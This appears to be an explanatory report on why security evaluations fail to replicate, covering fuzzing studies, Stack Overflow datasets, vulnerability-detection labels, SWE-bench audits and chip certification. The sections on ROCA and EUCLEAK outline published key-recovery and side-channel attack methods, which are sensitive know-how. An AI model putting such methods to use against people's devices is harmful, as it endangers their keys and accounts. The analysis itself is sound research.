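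DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how to alter files. In their re-run, Schloegel and colleagues built a control version that made those decisions at random, and they found no significant difference between the two. DARWIN may be slightly better than AFL, but there is little evidence that the evolutionary algorithm is the reason.

The team chose these eight papers because something in their evaluations had attracted attention, so problems were more likely than in a random sample. The results therefore do not show how often fuzzing research fails to replicate.

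### Changes in fuzzing evaluation

Researchers no longer have to build every comparison themselves. Google's FuzzBench, released in 2020, runs competing fuzzers on the same programs and computes the Mann–Whitney test and A12 automatically. Users still have to check the data behind these calculations. One comparison in FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024) includes 20 runs of LibAFL but only three of AFL and four of AFLFast. Even if every AFLFast run had beaten every AFL run, the p-value would have been 5.7%, so the test could not have found a significant difference between the two at the usual 5% level.

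A standard tool can also introduce the same error into every study that uses it. *The Things That Count* (2026) examined how FuzzBench measures coverage and found problems at every stage that could influence results. The choice of test programs also matters. *Fuzzing* (2022) found that several properties of a benchmark are strongly associated with how well a fuzzer does on it. A new fuzzer can therefore outperform others because the benchmark happens to suit it.

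Some recent comparisons follow the 2018 advice closely. *FirmReBugger* (2026) tested nine fuzzers for device software, with ten 24-hour runs on each target. It counted known bugs instead of crashes and measured how consistently each fuzzer found them across runs. Other researchers have begun to study the randomness itself. In *The unbearable randomness of fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive study of its sources. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation* proposes exploiting the randomness by splitting a run into several independent continuations when it finds a bug.

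Even replications can still rely on few runs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined a fuzzer for AI models that make sequences of decisions. A simpler version without coverage guidance did better than the original in three of four cases. That is a serious challenge to the method, but the graphs summarising the reproduction show medians of only three runs. The standard length of a run is also still under discussion, and one of the five questions in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) is whether the usual durations are long enough.

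### When the world has changed

Programmers answer one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow, often with short pieces of code, or *snippets*, that others copy into their own software. The site's owner releases the full archive every quarter, and security researchers use it to study insecure code. But users keep editing old answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes a snippet posted in January 2013 that had three weaknesses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the December 2018 archive and correctly recorded that the snippet had not been fixed. By July 2020, two of the three weaknesses had been fixed.

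Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies using archives from 2022 or 2023, and four gave significantly different results. The two whose results stayed stable examined the misuse of cryptography in Java code. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise to spot and fix such mistakes.

The best evidence of real change comes from Jallow and Bugiel's replication of a study of insecure Python code by Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz. They ran the published code on the old archive and got the original numbers. On the newer archive, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer was 4.9%, down from 18.1%. Because the method reproduced the old result, an error in the first study is unlikely to explain the drop. The site had changed, or at least the part of it that met the study's criteria. That part now held more answers but fewer than half as many snippets. Users with a high reputation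 were still about as likely as others to post insecure code.

The other differences are harder to interpret. A JavaScript study reported that every snippet broke at least one rule of a code-checking tool. Jallow and Bugiel found nine that broke no rules, which contradicts the claim but hardly matters among hundreds of thousands of snippets.

A much larger change concerned DICOS, a tool that flags insecure snippets. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are insecure, fell from 91% to 11%. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall to changes on the site. But when they ran the released tool on the old archive, it flagged 26,550 posts, not the 12,458 reported in the original paper. This mismatch between the code and the paper may have contributed to the fall as much as changes on the site did. Measuring the tool's precision on the old archive would help to separate the two effects.

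Jallow and Bugiel consider the earlier results "missing context" rather than wrong. They recommend that researchers analyse several dated versions of the archive and report a trend, as economists do with inflation. That works for Stack Overflow because the archive preserves old versions of each post, but most of the web has no such record. In their *SoK* survey, Olszewski and colleagues repeated a study of website cookies with data from 2021 and found that 15% of the 6,940 addresses no longer worked. They collected only 42% as many advertising cookies as the original team.

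### Recording what a replication changed

When a replication gives a new answer, readers need to know exactly what was different. Olszewski and colleagues propose a diagram for this, which they call the *Tree of Validity*. It divides an experiment into five layers:

- the problem, which is the question under study
- the domain, which is the setting, including the time and the population
- the method of gathering or processing data
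- the data
- the analysis that turns the data into a result

A repeat either keeps or changes each of the five layers, so the tree has 32 possible paths. A pure reproduction keeps all five. If the original authors have not released their code, for example, other researchers cannot follow the paths that need it. Researchers can also split a layer to show more detail, or add layers for what the attacker and the defender can do.

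Jallow and Bugiel repeated a study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that had used a code scanner called Cppcheck to count C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses on Stack Overflow. They kept the problem and most of the analysis, but changed the domain and the data by moving from the 2018 version of the site to the 2022 version. They also changed the method. The original code was not public and the old version of its language filter was no longer available, so they wrote their own version without the filter, and they used a newer release of Cppcheck. They found 30,254 weak snippets, compared with 11,748 in the original study, and concluded that the proportion of vulnerable code on the site had grown.

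An appendix to the paper gives the counts for each combination of scanner and archive. If the method layer is split into filter and scanner, each row below is a different path through the tree. The last column is the number of weak snippets divided by the number of snippets of at least five lines in the archive.

| Language filter | Scanner | Archive | Weak snippets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
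| Original | Original, version unknown | 2018 | 11,748 | 1.6% |
| Removed | Version 1.86 | 2018 | 16,533 | 2.3% |
| Removed | Version 2.13 | 2018 | 24,699 | 3.4% |
| Removed | Version 1.86 | 2022 | 20,450 | 2.2% |
| Removed | Version 2.13 | 2022 | 30,254 | 3.2% |

With either version of the scanner, the share fell slightly between 2018 and 2022. The apparent increase from 1.6% to 3.2% comes entirely from switching versions. Jallow and Bugiel say they reported the newer scanner's results because anyone doing the study later would have used it, and they acknowledge that the older one would have better isolated the effect of changes on the site. Their choice is reasonable for predicting what a new study would find, but the increase does not show that the site's code had become less secure.

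The change of method probably affects another of their findings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had counted 1,218 weak snippets that became safer through editing, and the repeat found only 221. New posts could lower the percentage of improved snippets, but not their number. Deletions and later edits could lower the number, but they are unlikely to have removed four out of five improved snippets.

Jallow and Bugiel's own artifact earned all three badges at USENIX Security, including the one for reproduced results. Evaluators who re-ran it would have obtained the same counts, produced by the same mixture of causes.

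The tree records that a layer changed, but not by how much or whether the change mattered, and Olszewski and colleagues concede that the choice of layers is subjective. If a team changes the scanner and the archive together, either change could explain a new result, and the tree doesn't show which one does. To find out, someone has to run the experiment with only the scanner changed and again with only the archive changed.

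## Shared datasets and the errors they spread

When two teams test their detectors on different data, a gap between their scores may come from the detectors or the data. Researchers can rule out the data by agreeing on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule. A public benchmark also lets anyone check a published score and stops authors from picking a test that suits their system.

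Studies that use the same benchmark also share its errors, so they are not fully independent checks of one another.

### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

An intrusion detection system watches a network or computer and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a large comparison of such systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation* describes the data from these tests as the first standard collection of its kind.

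Real traffic contains private messages, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base and mixed in attacks. Participants tuned their systems on labelled training data, then ran them on test data. The second round involved eight sites and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that false alarms stayed below ten a day.

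*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) examined the project's published record, mainly the 1998 round. False alarms come from background traffic, and McHugh found no evidence that the artificial traffic would trigger them as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry plenty of odd but harmless data, much of it from badly written software, and the laboratory apparently included little of it. Traffic volume was also low. On four days McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a simulated base with hundreds of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, a system that raised ten a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise about a hundred in that building.

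The attacks were unrepresentative too. The 1998 data had 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine and only 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, although probes were by far the most common type of attack in practice. Of the 120 test attacks, 85 targeted just three computers, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

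McHugh also did not show that these faults changed the results. McHugh argued that people who build an artificial test have the burden of showing that its artificiality does not affect the outcome, and that they should publish enough for others to repeat the work. McHugh acknowledged that no other substantial data existed for repeatable comparisons, and researchers outside the project were already using this collection.

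McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier on a precedent from speech research. Moshier had compared techniques for spotting words in recordings and found that the comparisons were generally invalid, because the results changed with a different set of recordings. The results became stable only when the set was much larger.

### Labels taken from security fixes

Researchers who train models to detect vulnerable code need thousands of labelled examples. Labelling by experts is slow, so most large datasets take their labels from the history of real software. When programmers repair a flaw, they save the changes as a *commit*. Dataset builders collect commits that fix vulnerabilities and identify the functions (named blocks of code) that each commit changed. They label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new versions, and any functions the commit did not change, as safe.

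This method assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) give a counterexample from zstd, a file compression library. One commit added a missing size check to one function and debugging messages to three others. BigVul, a popular dataset, labels all four functions as vulnerable.

Other errors arise when a fix to one function forces changes in the functions that call it, or when a commit has nothing to do with security. The commits in Devign, another popular dataset, were found by searching commit descriptions for security-related words. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) attributed 54% of the false labels in its Devign sample to wrongly chosen commits.

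In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to do better with PrimeVul, a dataset they made by merging four older ones and removing duplicates. They kept a function's "vulnerable" label only if its commit changed no other function, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team found to be correct.

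| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | – | 92% |

Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions by hand, and took the BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's makers. Risse and colleagues read 100 functions from each dataset. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 5, try to trigger the flaw behind each of the 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets, which cost about $60,000. The agent left a third of the DiverseVul labels undecided, so the true share there may be well above 56%.

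Experts don't always agree on what counts as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen compared the verdicts of Risse and colleagues with those of an earlier team of auditors on the same 70 BigVul functions. The teams agreed on 77% of the functions, compared with the 49% expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, is (0.77 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.55, usually considered moderate. The teams disagreed partly because the earlier team could accept a label if the function merely called a vulnerable one. Some of the reported error therefore depends on definitions, but labeling a debugging message as a vulnerability is wrong under any sensible definition.

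Duplicates cause a different problem, because a model can correctly label a function from memory if its training data included a copy. Ding and colleagues found exact copies in the training data for 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in a dataset called CVEfixes. DiverseVul's makers had removed duplicates, but 3.3% remained because their method treated the same code with different spacing as different code. Most dataset builders also split their data at random, so a model could train on a repaired function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

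### High scores without detection

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a language model for code, on BigVul and then on PrimeVul. The usual measure in this field is the *F1 score*, which is high only if a detector has both high precision and high *recall*, the share of vulnerable functions that it flags.

| StarCoder2 trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
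| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

The fall from 68% to 3% exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a model trained on wrong labels should do badly when the labels are right. Training on PrimeVul is a fairer test, and F1 still fell by almost three-quarters. Accuracy hardly moved because vulnerable functions are rare. A program that labeled every function safe would be 97.3% accurate on PrimeVul's test set, slightly better than StarCoder2.

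PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which often differ by only a line or two. Even after training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs.

Risse and colleagues asked how models could have scored so well on the older data. They trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a function, not the order of the words. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published system had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48%. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop. The results show that a high score on BigVul or Devign is poor evidence that a model can find flaws, though they do not prove that the published systems relied on word counts.

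Risse and colleagues also questioned the task that most papers set, which is to judge one function in isolation. A function that divides by a number it receives, for example, is dangerous only if some other part of the program can pass it a zero. They judged that all 151 truly vulnerable functions in their samples needed such context to be identified as vulnerable. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. They concluded that there was no evidence that machine learning can identify vulnerabilities in single functions. That goes a little too far, because a detector can be right more often than chance without being certain. An unchecked division is more suspicious than a checked one, whatever the rest of the program does.

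Of the 81 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 53 used the BigVul, Devign or ReVeal dataset. If many of them report that one kind of model detects vulnerabilities well, their agreement adds little evidence, because the same false labels and telltale words could have raised all their scores. Switching to a newer dataset may not make a test independent. PrimeVul, for example, contains functions from BigVul, though with stricter labels.

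Even scores on the same dataset may not be comparable. Ding and colleagues report an F1 of 65% for a model called CodeT5 on BigVul, while Zhang and Chen report 88%. The two teams trained the model separately and may have used different versions of it or divided the data differently.

### Detectors in 2026

Judging whether a single function is vulnerable is still hard. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) built a detector that uses a language model's internal representations of a function instead of asking the model for an answer. It was 60% accurate on PrimeVul's test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A slower detector that reasons in several steps reached 59% with the same model. The paper that introduced the slower detector reported 63.6% with GPT-4o, which Lbath and Amini could not replicate. In a separate test on software projects absent from its training data, REVA's performance fell by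 less than three percentage points, so it has evidently learned something about vulnerable code, though not much.

Zhang and Chen measured how much wrong labels had inflated the scores of older detectors. They tested the trained models on corrected data without retraining them. F1 fell for all five detectors on both BigVul and DiverseVul. On BigVul, the F1 of one detector, LineVul, fell from 86% to 59%, and its precision fell from 91% to 47%. The correction also removed duplicates and undecided cases, so wrong labels may not account for the whole drop.

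AI agents that can explore and run a whole program score much higher, though on a different task. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code, using the model GLM-5.3, succeeds on 84.5% of tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. This figure is not comparable with REVA's 60%, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. But the agent has context that is missing when a function is shown alone.

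Some newer benchmarks also require better evidence than a label. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, examined 24 datasets built around executable tests or attacks. The labels in 23 of them had been independently checked, but only 12 of the 24 datasets were publicly available. *VulContextBench* (2026) scores agents on whether they retrieve the code relevant to a flaw. Agents often open the right code but leave it out of their reports, which a yes-or-no score would not reveal.

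### When flaws are rare

A detector that looks excellent on a benchmark can be nearly useless in practice, even if every label is right. Suppose a detector flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 5% of safe ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 functions.

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 4.5%, as in BigVul | 405 | 478 | 46% |
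| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The detector is the same in each row. A flag is 18 times as likely for a vulnerable function as for a safe one (0.90/0.05), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by 18. This turns odds of 1 to 1 into 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

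REVA flagged 40% of the safe functions in its test and, by implication, 60% of the vulnerable ones. In code where 1% of functions are vulnerable, only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct at those rates. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the safe functions in the test were near-copies of vulnerable ones, and safe functions in ordinary code should be easier to recognize. Lbath and Amini intend REVA as a quick first filter that passes suspicious functions to a slower agent.

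The rarity of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul explains only a little of StarCoder2's drop in F1. If its precision and recall on BigVul were both 68%, moving to a test set with 2.7% vulnerable functions, as in PrimeVul, would lower its F1 to about 61%, but its F1 on PrimeVul was 18%.

Ding and colleagues recommend holding the false-alarm rate at a level developers could tolerate, such as 0.5%, and reporting how many flaws the detector misses at that rate. StarCoder2 missed 90%, even after training on PrimeVul.

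### SWE-bench Verified

AI companies also use shared benchmarks to show how well their models write software. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and the faulty ones had been discarded.

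They still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. One task was to add a feature to Pylint, a code-checking tool. The hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

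The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI chose for being hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A program that solved every other task would score about 84%, unless it guessed or remembered what the faulty tests required. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement.

OpenAI also found signs of *leakage*, meaning that test material had ended up in training data. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that was not in the task description, yet GPT-5.2 produced it from memory in its written reasoning, along with the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini reproduced one task's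 description and solution when given only the task's number.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI writes that such exposure makes success more likely, but it does not estimate by how much. The company had a motive to criticise the benchmark, because its own models competed on it and progress had slowed, but also a motive to defend it, because it had helped to create it. Readers can check what OpenAI says about the Pylint tests, which are public.

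OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. In one task, The Decoder reported, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, on July 8 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

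The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score passes 587 tasks, but OpenAI's automated review left only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement.

### Open and private test sets

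Anyone can look for faults in an open test set or repeat a published result. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the scores correctly, but not that the tasks were sound, since both organisations used the same tests.

But open tests can leak into a model's training data. Nong and colleagues point out that when a developer does not disclose that data, nobody can assume it excludes a given test. They found that 49 of the 90 vulnerability datasets to which the problem applied did not address leakage.

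Private tests, including those that governments run on AI models, are harder to leak, but outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in both coding benchmarks by reading the tasks, the tests and the original solutions. If a private benchmark had as many broken tasks, its published scores would look just as precise, and only its operator could discover them. The public also has to trust the operator not to show the questions to a favoured company. Even an honest operator may reveal the questions by testing a model on its developer's computers, where the developer could record them.

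The case for private tests is getting stronger for models that train on much of the public internet, and OpenAI now calls for more private tests. But a private test needs an outside audit of its questions, because the public cannot correct its mistakes. An open test is usually better for a small detector whose training data are known, since researchers can search those data for copies of the test items.

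Leakage has partial remedies. OpenAI suggests putting public tests behind a password and adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find the file and remove it from their training data. The string helps only if developers search for it. Lbath and Amini plan to test their detector on vulnerabilities that became public after the underlying language model's training ended, which avoids leakage until a newer model is trained on data that includes them.

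The operator of a private benchmark could also publish a hash commitment to its questions before testing begins and release the questions when it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the questions and look for faulty ones. However, they could do this only after people had relied on the scores.

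## Certified chips and an audited encryption program

A government agency that buys smart cards or firewalls usually can't take them apart to see whether they are secure, so it asks for a certificate. The main international standard for such certificates is the *Common Criteria*. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. *Chain of Trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart cards account for about a third of all certificates.

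### How a product gets its certificate

Patel (2026) describes the evaluation process in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, drawing on experience as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory. An evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

1. The vendor writes a *security target*, which sets out which part of the product is under evaluation and what security functions that part has.
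2. The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it.
3. The laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's own manuals, runs the prescribed tests, looks for vulnerabilities and records its evidence in a technical report.
4. The national body reviews that report and issues the certificate.

The public can read the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's technical report stays confidential. Outsiders therefore rarely know which attacks the laboratory tried.

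The laboratory examines only what the security target covers. If a vendor leaves out a popular feature, or declares that another system will handle logins, the laboratory does not test that part. *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Švenda, 2025) gives the example of a Samsung smart-card chip certified in July 2024. The chip includes circuitry for new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, but its certification documents claim no security for that circuitry. Common Criteria certifications have seven levels of thoroughness, an idea that proposals for auditing AI companies have borrowed. The chip is certified at level 6, and a buyer could easily assume that this level applies to the whole chip.

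A certificate also covers only one version of the product, set up in one particular way. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), one of the national bodies that issue certificates, states on them that they are neither an endorsement nor a warranty (BSI, 2024).

The European Union now has a common scheme, the EUCC, in place of its members' separate national ones. It uses the same technical standard, but its rules are EU law, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The scheme has two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". Certificates normally last at most five years, and their holders have to investigate vulnerabilities discovered after certification. The European Commission (2025) has since amended the rules on certifying a whole series of products and on keeping certificates up to date. These rules should help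 with outdated certificates, but the vendor is still the laboratory's customer.

### ROCA

The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of the security chips in identity cards, passports and computers. In 2017, researchers based mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that many of Infineon's certified chips generated weak encryption keys. The flaw became known as ROCA, and *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, explains how it worked.

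The keys were for RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA key is made from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is secure because nobody can work back from the product to the primes in a reasonable time. A chip should choose the primes almost at random, but Infineon's code built each prime *p* from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M, a fixed number that anyone can calculate. Only k and a differ from one key to the next. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62. The prime therefore contains 99 bits of randomness. Infineon probably used the formula because finding random primes is slow on a small chip.

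A technique from the 1990s, Coppersmith's method, can recover a prime from about half its bits. An attacker who guesses a correctly knows the remainder of p after division by M, which is more than enough information. Because a has far too many possible values to try, the researchers replaced M with one of its divisors. This left enough information in the remainder for Coppersmith's method and reduced the number of guesses to a manageable level. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the most common length, would take at most 141 years on a single processor core. The work is easy to divide among many computers, and renting them would have cost about $40,000. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would have cost $76.

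Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Švenda, one of the team, now estimates that one to two billion chips were. In Estonia, where citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online, the team checked the keys of about a tenth of the population. More than half of the keys on ordinary cards were vulnerable. Estonia blocked the affected cards on November 3, 2017, and officials said they had seen no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

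The researchers worked out the formula from the keys, without seeing Infineon's code. They generated over 60 million keys with 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smart card, compared the results, and found that Infineon's primes left an unusual pattern of remainders when divided by small numbers. They then used the formula to build a test that takes microseconds and needs only the public half of a key. Anyone could use it to find out whether their own key was affected, without trusting Infineon, the laboratory or the researchers.

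The team announced the flaw on October 16, 2017, but withheld the details of the attack for two weeks. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) present the episode as a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from a limited disclosure.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the numbers were prime and the keys worked. Nemec and colleagues also write that Infineon supplied the code for certification only in compiled form, which is much harder to read than source code. An evaluator who saw the formula in source code might well have questioned it.

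### EUCLEAK

In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, published another flaw in Infineon's code. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrates it on a YubiKey 5, a popular USB device for logging in to websites. Roche believes the flaw affected every Infineon security chip that used the company's own code for ECDSA, a widely used type of digital signature.

Each time a device makes an ECDSA signature, it chooses a new secret number, the *nonce*. The nonce has to stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate the device's private key, d:

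d = r⁻¹(k × s − h) mod N

In this formula k is the nonce, r and s make up the signature, h is a fingerprint of the signed message, and N is a fixed public number. To make a signature, the chip has to calculate the inverse of the nonce, a kind of division. The time this took on Infineon's chips depended slightly on the number being inverted. As a precaution, the chip first disguised the nonce by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number. But there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so a computer can try them all. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions, worked out the disguised nonce from the timing, and then tried possible multipliers until one gave the private key.

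An attacker would need about €10,000 of equipment and a few minutes with the device, and would have to open its case. If the account also has a password, the attacker would need that too. Roche advises people to keep using affected devices because they still protect against phishing, a much more common danger.

A YubiKey is hard to study because its owner cannot choose or see the keys inside it. Roche therefore bought a cheap programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip, loaded it with known keys and compared its emissions with the calculations it must have been doing. Most of this work took place in early 2022. An attack failed in 2023, and Roche closed the project that summer. Roche reopened it in early 2024, then broke the smart card in March and the YubiKey in April.

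### Why 80 evaluations found nothing

Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. During that time the affected chips and code went through about 80 certification evaluations, all at one of the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would be 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. With a 1% chance each, it would be 45%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations shared a blind spot and should not count as 80 separate searches. Both are probably true. Janovsky and colleagues note that vendors may certify related products separately even when the products share components. A laboratory that has already examined a component has little reason to start over.

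The whole field had overlooked part of the problem. Roche found no earlier attack of this kind on Infineon's method of inverting numbers, and quotes a 2020 paper that called the method safe, so a laboratory working through a list of known attacks would have had none to try. But cryptographers had known since 2001 that a few leaked bits from each of several nonces can reveal the private key, and Roche was surprised that the duration of such a sensitive operation varied. An evaluator could have raised the same concern without knowing how to exploit the leak. Perhaps one did and accepted the 32-bit disguise as sufficient, but outsiders cannot find out because the technical reports are confidential.

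Lack of source code is a less convincing explanation here than it was for ROCA, because the laboratories can read Infineon's source code during an evaluation, according to Roche. Lack of time is more plausible. In Švenda's view, the laboratories have excellent equipment and know a lot about attacks, but a four-week evaluation rarely leaves time for creative ideas. Academics can return to a problem for years, as Roche did. Švenda also sees a conflict between analysing a product rigorously and keeping its vendor as a customer.

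These two failures are weak evidence of how many flaws certification catches, because the public usually never hears of a flaw that a laboratory finds and the vendor repairs before the product goes on sale. Švenda lists 26 publicly known vulnerabilities in security hardware, 16 of which academics found without help from a vendor or laboratory, and warns that the list is biased. Academics need publications and independent security companies benefit from publicity, so both have a reason to announce the flaws they find. These incentives also give outside researchers a reason to exaggerate, although others can check a working attack.

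In late 2024, the security company NCC Group was asked to replicate Roche's attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the company's staff did so in two weeks, using equipment they had partly built themselves. Finding the flaw had taken two years, but replicating the attack was quicker because Roche had published the method in detail.

The public can confirm the flaw from published evidence but has to take Infineon's repair largely on trust. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the corrected code, but Roche declined because the correction would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left that job to the certification laboratory. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI later issued new certificates for three updated products and said that the German identity card was not vulnerable. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had meanwhile replaced Infineon's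 code with its own in new devices, though owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them. Roche measured two of the new devices and found that this attack no longer worked.

### The TrueCrypt audit

TrueCrypt was a free program for encrypting computer disks. Anyone could read its source code, but its developers were anonymous. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, some users worried that TrueCrypt contained a *backdoor*, a deliberate weakness that would let someone get around the encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green and others founded the Open Crypto Audit Project and raised money from the public to find out.

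NCC Group's *iSEC Completes TrueCrypt Audit* lists the project's three goals: to settle questions about TrueCrypt's licence, to make it possible to rebuild exactly the same program from the source code, and to have experts analyse the code. The professional audit dealt with the third goal.

In early 2014, iSEC Partners, a company owned by NCC Group, examined the startup code of TrueCrypt's Windows version and its *driver*, the part that works inside the operating system. It found 11 issues, none of high severity, according to The Hacker News (2015). iSEC published its full report after correcting some spelling mistakes and removing its consultants' phone numbers. TrueCrypt's developers abandoned the program in May 2014 and told users that it was not secure, but the audit project went ahead with a second phase. *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review* (Balducci, Devlin and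 Ritter, 2015) examined the encryption itself and reported four vulnerabilities, two of them rated high severity. According to Threatpost, none let an attacker bypass the encryption.

Green worried most about how TrueCrypt generated random numbers. The program got some of the randomness it needed to create keys from Windows, and if the request failed, it continued without warning the user. Green thought such a failure very unlikely, and TrueCrypt had other sources of randomness. Green concluded in Cryptography Engineering's *Truecrypt report* (2015) that TrueCrypt was "a relatively well-designed piece of crypto software" and that the auditors had found no evidence of deliberate backdoors.

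About six months later, James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, reported two more flaws in the Windows driver. The more serious one let a malicious program already running on the computer take full control of it. Neither flaw would have helped a thief read an encrypted disk that was switched off, so Green's conclusion about the encryption still stood. But iSEC had examined the driver and missed both flaws.

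The vendor had not paid for this audit, and the auditors had all the source code and published their findings, but they still missed a serious flaw in code they had been hired to check. The two phases mostly covered different parts of the program, so the driver got only one thorough review. Readers could work this out because the reports describe what each phase covered, whereas nobody outside the process can tell what each of Infineon's 80 evaluations covered.

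| | Certification of Infineon's chips | Research behind ROCA and EUCLEAK | TrueCrypt audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The vendor | The researchers' own institutions | Public donations |
| What the checkers could see | The chip's design and at least some source code | Devices they had bought and the keys or emissions these produced | All the source code |
| What the public can read | The security target and certification report | The full method | The full reports |
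| What the outcome supports | One version passed the laboratory's tests for the functions it claimed | The flaw exists, since the attack works | Experts found no backdoor in the parts they examined |
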